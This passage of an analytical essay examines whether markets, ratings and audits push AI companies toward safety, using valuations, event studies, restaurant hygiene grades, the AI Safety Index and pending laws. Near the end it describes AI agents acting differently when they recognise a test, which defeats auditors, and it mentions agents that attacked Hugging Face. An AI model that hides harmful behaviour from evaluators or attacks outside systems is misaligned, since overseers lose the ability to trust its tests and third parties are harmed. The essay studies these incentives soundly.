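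*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, argues that Anthropic loosened its safety commitments in steps, and that "every step happened at a higher valuation". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout, so any policy change, even a stricter one, would have come at a higher valuation than the last.

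Anthropic's spending plans may put more pressure on it than any shareholder does. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. It could pay a year's bills during a long pause, but would struggle to pay for the following years without the revenue expected from new models.

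Some of its investors also profit from that spending. Alongside the public sale, Anthropic raised $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make AI chips or rent out computers. If Anthropic slowed down, their shares in it could lose value and they could sell less to it. These figures don't prove that any of them has asked Anthropic to hurry.

### How investors priced the incidents of 2026

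OpenAI's valuation rose a great deal in the year its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* gives the figures for its funding rounds.

| 2026 | Event | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | Raises $122 billion | $852 billion |
| July | Its agents attack Hugging Face | – |
| Late September | Reportedly seeks at least $30 billion | $1.4 trillion |
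| November | Receives the first $11 billion or so | $1.25 trillion |

Investors evidently didn't think the attack had ruined the company, since in November they paid 47% more for it than in March. But the increase doesn't show that the attack cost OpenAI nothing. If growth alone would have doubled its value to $1.7 trillion, a price of $1.4 trillion would mean a loss of $300 billion. The September figure was also only what OpenAI hoped to get. And a private valuation comes from the people who chose to invest, so those the attack scared away affected it only if there were enough of them to make OpenAI lower the price.

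OpenAI did lower the price by 11%, and expected to raise no more than $20 billion. The reported reasons were worries about AI companies' spending and possible new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections. Fear that politics would slow AI down had set off a global fall in technology shares. The attack may have contributed indirectly if it made voters or politicians more hostile to AI. Still, the reported concern was that AI companies might have to slow down, not that they might cause another accident.

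Investors' reaction to the attack might have been a fair estimate of what it would cost OpenAI, even if it may have left out most of the danger to everyone else. ChatGPT kept growing, and one break-in at another company was unlikely to lead to damages large enough to matter to a company worth a trillion dollars.

Before Anthropic's share sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company has to balance their interests with a public purpose. Investors had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in early October, before the market fell. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but raised the price to $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar rights. It sold 980 million shares at that price, more than it had first offered. Its prospectus, which investors could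 read before buying, mentioned human extinction. Investors might have paid even more for a company that cared only about profit, or Anthropic's reputation for safety might have raised the price.

### Share prices after AI failures

Researchers can learn more from companies that are already listed, because their shares have a new price every day. An event study compares a share's return after some news with the return it would normally have had:

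**abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)**

The researcher estimates a and b from the months before the event. They describe how the share usually moves with the market.

On 8 February 2023 journalists noticed that Google's Bard chatbot had made a mistake about a space telescope in its own advertisement. Alphabet's shares fell by 7.7% that day, which cut its market value by about $100 billion. The Nasdaq index fell by 1.7%, so Alphabet fell by 6 percentage points more than the index. In February 2024 the shares fell by about 4.5% in a day after Google's Gemini produced historically absurd images of people, while the market hardly moved. The share price recovered in about two months the first time and about three weeks the second, though other news helped.

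Both falls were large, but the telescope mistake injured nobody. Investors were probably worried that Google was losing to Microsoft and OpenAI. That kind of fall punishes a company for seeming to lag behind its rivals, and it could encourage managers to release the next model sooner.

Data breaches are a closer comparison for harm to customers. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004), Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their value within two days of announcing a breach. A fall that size would take about $23 billion off the $1.1 trillion that Anthropic's existing shares were worth at the offer price. Amodei's holding of about 245 million shares, worth about $24 billion after the first day of trading, would lose about $500 million. So a listed AI company's managers have strong financial reasons to avoid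 an accident that frightens investors. But a long safety delay would cost Amodei $2.4 billion if it cut the share price by 10%.

### Should a socially minded AI company maximise profit?

Some investors would say that a company serves society best by making as much money as it can, as the economist Milton Friedman famously argued in 1970. A working paper published by the International Monetary Fund tests this for AI. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, imagine a company with a monopoly on an AI that can do people's jobs. It cares about profit, about people's welfare and about avoiding sudden falls in wages. Its best price satisfies

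**(P − MC) / P = M / ε**

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. ε measures how sensitive customers are to price, so if ε is 2, a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 2%. M sums up the company's motives, and is 1 for a company that cares only about profit. Caring about the total benefit to society pushes M towards 0, and wanting to protect wages pushes it up. Concern about inequality can push it either way, depending on whether the AI replaces poorer or richer workers.

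Suppose MC is $10 and ε is 2. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Company's aim | M | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit, ignoring profit | 0 | $10.00 | 400 | 0 |
| Profit and total benefit | 0.5 | $13.33 | 225 | 75 |
| Profit only | 1 | $20.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit and stable wages | 1.2 | $25.00 | 64 | 96 |

Sales and profit are percentages of what the profit-only company achieves.

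Lehr and Restrepo then apply the formula to 525 American jobs, assuming that AI could do each one at half the cost of a worker. A company that values both profit and welfare should charge less than the profit-maximising price for all of them, because the gains from cheaper AI far outweigh its effects on inequality. A company that cares about profit and stable wages should charge more at first, while workers adjust. One that gives welfare and stability equal weight should start near the profit-maximising price and move closer to cost later.

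The paper concludes that an AI company with a lot of market power does the most good by not exploiting it, except perhaps in the very short run, so it doesn't support maximising shareholders' returns. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but following this advice would cost Anthropic's shareholders money.

Lehr and Restrepo's advice is also only about AI that is already safe. They deliberately leave out existential risk and consider only AI that is narrow or does what people want. Harm to outsiders could reverse their result. If each unit in the example also did $10 of harm to people who weren't buying it, the best price for society would be $20, the sum of the cost and the harm. The profit-only company would happen to charge that price, while a generous company that charged $13.33 would sell more than twice as much of the harmful product. If the harm were $15 a unit, even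 the profit-only company would sell too much.

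## Can ratings and audits let buyers judge safety?

Customers and investors can reward safer AI products only if they can tell which products are safer. Few of them could test a model properly, but others could test it and publish the results. A trusted rating raises p in the rule for the company's decision, the share of the harm to buyers that they notice and act on.

The invented chatbot company could spend $20 million to avoid $200 million of harm a year. Buyers bore half the harm and acted on a tenth of their share (p = 0.1), so the measure was worth $10 million to the company, and it refused. If a rating raised p to 0.5, the measure would be worth $50 million and the company would pay for it. Any p above 0.2 would be enough, so the rating doesn't have to reach every buyer.

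However, a rating does nothing for harm that buyers don't bear.

| s | p | Gain to the company | Does it pay the $20m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $10m | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $50m | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | $1m | No |
| 0.05 | 1 | $10m | No |
| 0 | 1 | $0 | No |

If buyers bear only a twentieth of the harm, the company will refuse even when every buyer reads and believes the rating. Outsiders' lawyers might still use a published test in court to show that the company knew about a danger, which would raise L, the expected damages, but not p.

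### Hygiene cards in Los Angeles

The best-known test of whether ratings work comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From January 1998 inspectors left a card after each visit, showing an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and just the number for anything lower.

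In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and used tax records to measure their revenue. Inspectors visited at random times, so in early 1998 some restaurants had a card and similar ones did not. Cities within the county also began requiring restaurants to display the cards on different dates.

Before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene score did, evidently because customers didn't know which kitchens inspectors had found dirty. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year in revenue.

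Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, mostly because the county changed how it calculated them. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points of the rise to compulsory cards. Where displaying the card was voluntary, scores still rose by 3.25 points. One explanation from economic theory is that if the best restaurants display an A, customers become suspicious of those that display nothing, so restaurants with a B display theirs too, and so on down the scale. But Jin and Leslie warn that owners may instead have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

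### Did fewer people fall ill?

A higher score doesn't prove that a kitchen is cleaner, because inspectors might become more lenient once a low grade can drive customers away. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records and found that the cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited this result in 61% of the public debates it identified about adopting such grades.

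The 20% comes from comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. In its simplest form, the comparison is

**effect = (change in Los Angeles) − (change elsewhere)**

This comparison is valid only if, without the cards, illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as illness elsewhere. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that the trends would probably have differed anyway. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years earlier, and illness there was already falling from its 1994 peak when the cards were introduced.

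They then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, which had not introduced cards, and found the same "effect" there. In Handan-Nader and Ho's version, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019), the estimates correspond to a fall of about 27% in Los Angeles under compulsory cards and about the same in the neighbouring counties in 1999.

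Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in a reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho find this implausible, because the region covers 55,000 square miles and the fall appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own count, even restaurants in Los Angeles had no card for about 85% of that quarter.

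The critics' case is more convincing. They didn't challenge the revenue result or the rise in scores, so there is still good evidence that customers respond to a clear grade. But without the hospital result, it is harder to rule out that scores rose simply because inspectors became more lenient, rather than because kitchens became cleaner. The cards may still have prevented some illness. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better methods can't reliably detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions.

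Evidence from New York City offers some support for the cards. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after the city introduced letter grades, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. That comparison also depends on infections in the two places otherwise following the same trend.

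Leslie, in an article from UCLA, attributed the cards' success to their being easy for customers to use, since people saw a simple grade at the door before deciding whether to go in. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he was less hopeful about rating health insurers because some people want the cheapest care and others the best. He also expected insurers to work towards whatever earned the top grade, even if that wasn't what mattered most.

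### Crash tests and plane crashes

Car buyers already have safety ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by car insurers, puts new cars through standard crash tests and rates how well they protect people. Drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". This shows that the ratings reflect real differences in safety, but not how much of the improvement in cars since the 1990s came from buyers reading them, since carmakers also faced regulators and lawsuits.

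In 2012 the institute added a test that hits only the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened their designs. Four years later it crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs rated "good" on the driver's side, and only one earned a "good" rating there too. The institute could discover this because it chose the tests itself, and it soon began rating the passenger's side.

Plane crashes are widely reported, so airlines show how customers and investors respond to safety failures they can learn about without a rating. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Borenstein and Zimmerman compared airlines' share prices and passenger numbers before and after fatal accidents. An airline lost about 1% of its stock market value on average, much less than the accident cost society. They found little sign that accidents drove passengers away from the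 airline before the industry was deregulated in 1978, and only weak evidence that they did after deregulation.

Passengers weren't necessarily careless, because one crash is weak evidence about the chance of another. It is stronger evidence if the airline caused it. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) separated crashes by cause and found that airlines' share prices fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. They attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums. So even though airline crashes are very visible, market discipline depended on people being able to work out who was at fault, and much of it came through insurers.

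Some AI failures are easy to trace, such as the attack on Hugging Face, where the public soon learned whose agents were responsible. But someone harmed by bad medical advice from an AI may never connect the harm with the advice, just as someone with food poisoning may never connect it with the meal. To judge the risk of harms like that, AI buyers would need something like the hygiene grade posted in a restaurant window.

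### The grades AI companies get now

The closest equivalent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each one a survey. Seven outside experts, including David Krueger, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

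| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
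| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

"Current harms" includes models' scores on standard safety tests, users' privacy, past incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds people's abilities.

The overall grade could mislead an ordinary buyer. Meta came fourth, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms, which a user might care about more than a company's whistleblowing policy. Leslie has the same worry about insurers, that one grade can't serve people who want different things. Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so it got the same C as Google DeepMind even though its score was closer to a C+.

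The index also rates companies, not products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, came last. It told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The NDTV article also swaps two companies' ranks, listing DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth, so a reader who relied on it would think that DeepSeek, with an F, had beaten Z.ai, with a D−.

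The Future of Life Institute is independent of the companies but isn't neutral about AI policy. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a halt to work on superintelligence. A company could disagree with the statement and still make a safe product. A bigger weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true.

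Much of the index concerns harm to people other than the buyer, such as military use and catastrophic risk. Journalists and lawmakers can use those grades, but the grades give buyers little reason to pay more because s is low for these harms.

### Ratings for parents and reports by developers

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, gives advice that is much easier to follow. In *Character.AI*, it says that nobody under 18 should use the app of that name. Its testers found that the app relied on users to give their true age, and that some protections for teenagers disappeared in voice mode. A parent can act on this advice without knowing anything about AI. The harm falls on the parent's own child, so s is high.

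The review describes the app as it was before November 2025, when teenagers could still chat freely with the characters. Parents could have learned of the danger from it before the company changed its policy. It also shows how quickly a rating goes out of date. Restaurants display hygiene cards on the door, but parents have to look for this review, and many won't unless they are already worried.

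Developers publish much more detail in system cards, the reports on abilities, dangers and test results that they release with new models. These are valuable to specialists, but they don't give an ordinary buyer an independent assessment, because the developer decides which tests to run and what to say about them. Two companies that test for different things can both report good results, and the buyer has no way to compare them.

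Ratings of how models behave are starting to appear. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports on one that compares leading models working as autonomous agents. The models differed widely in safety, and those that anyone can download did worst. A business choosing an agent to work on its files could use these ratings.

### Do buyers use any of this?

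There is no good evidence that the index has changed what people buy. In the three months after the July edition, visits to Claude grew faster than visits to ChatGPT, while visits to Gemini fell slightly. Their makers' grades follow the same order, but Claude was already growing fastest before July, and three assistants could easily fall into that order by chance. Zou's survey of AI users found that most didn't know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations, so it is unlikely that many had read a report on corporate governance.

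The companies don't behave as if a low grade harms them much. If buyers treated silence as a bad sign, as the theory about voluntary hygiene cards assumes, every company but the worst would want to answer the survey. Four of the nine didn't answer, including xAI, which had done so for earlier editions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety plan, but the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the US and Europe were approaching at the time.

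Ratings may have more effect when a shop or a large buyer acts on them for others. In early December 2026, Amazon began to require approval for AI toys and removed most unapproved chatbot toys aimed at children, according to *AI safety*, a page of news summaries from AIAIAI.FYI. Parents who shop there get some protection without reading any reports. A company's purchasing department could protect its staff in the same way.

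### Why outsiders need to see inside

A rater who only talks to a chatbot can't find rare harms. In the invented example, the dangerous chatbot seriously harmed 3 in 100,000 users a year and the safer one 1 in 100,000. Even a rater who simulated a year's use by 100,000 people would expect only 3 cases from one and 1 from the other, a difference that could easily be luck. The rater would need about a million simulated users to be confident which was safer. The company has records of millions of real users, so an auditor with access to them could learn far more than any outside tester.

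Access matters even more if models behave differently when they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues warn is becoming more common.

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. An auditor gives it 1,000 test tasks. If the agent recognises none of them, the auditor can expect about 10 failures and will almost certainly see at least one. If it recognises 95% of them, the expected number of failures falls to 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that the auditor will see none and report no problems, even though the agent would still cause harm in 1% of real tasks.

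In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model might likewise learn to detect tests and behave better during them, without anyone intending it. The equivalent of road measurements for AI is to study what models do in real use, which raises privacy problems. METR's new access at Anthropic, for example, excludes users' data.

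### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to be lenient, as the dispute over Anthropic's choice of Accenture showed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested how much this can matter. It covered 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. About half kept the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements.

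Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the source of the money mattered more than the checks. But AI companies and lawmakers could copy all of the changes.

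The Future of Life Institute has begun to ask AI companies about their evaluators' financial ties and how much those evaluators depend on the companies for business. Buyers would want the same information when they read that a model has passed an "independent" test.

### What the new rules would add

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers of advanced AI to undergo annual audits from 2028. How much this helps buyers will depend on how much of each audit the developers have to publish. If only officials see the important parts, the audits could still make companies more careful by making fines or lawsuits more likely, but p would not change. California's SB 53 already divides information this way. Large developers must publish their safety plans and a report on each new model, but they send their reports of serious incidents to a state agency.

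California's AB 1405 would create a public registry of people and firms that audit AI systems. A buyer could look up who had examined a product, which is worth knowing if anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, but the registry wouldn't include the auditor's findings.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors much sooner, and that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire them. But each company will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system. Unless the companies agree to publish the findings, the main readers will be their own directors. The directors may learn something useful, but most buyers won't be able to use the findings to compare companies' safety.

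An annual audit of an AI company can also go out of date quickly. Los Angeles inspected restaurants only about twice a year, but a kitchen doesn't usually change completely between inspections. OpenAI began to release Astra three months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July grades. Auditors can partly solve this problem by examining how a company tests its models and decides whether to release them, because those procedures change more slowly than the models.

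Three bills in Congress would go further. Each would have a new regulator set up an evaluation system and would give the government power to block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, independent organisations would do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, so the testers' jobs would not depend on the company they were testing. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. Ratings cannot make customers pay to prevent that harm. But the SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Future of Life Institute should publish three more sets of grades in that time.
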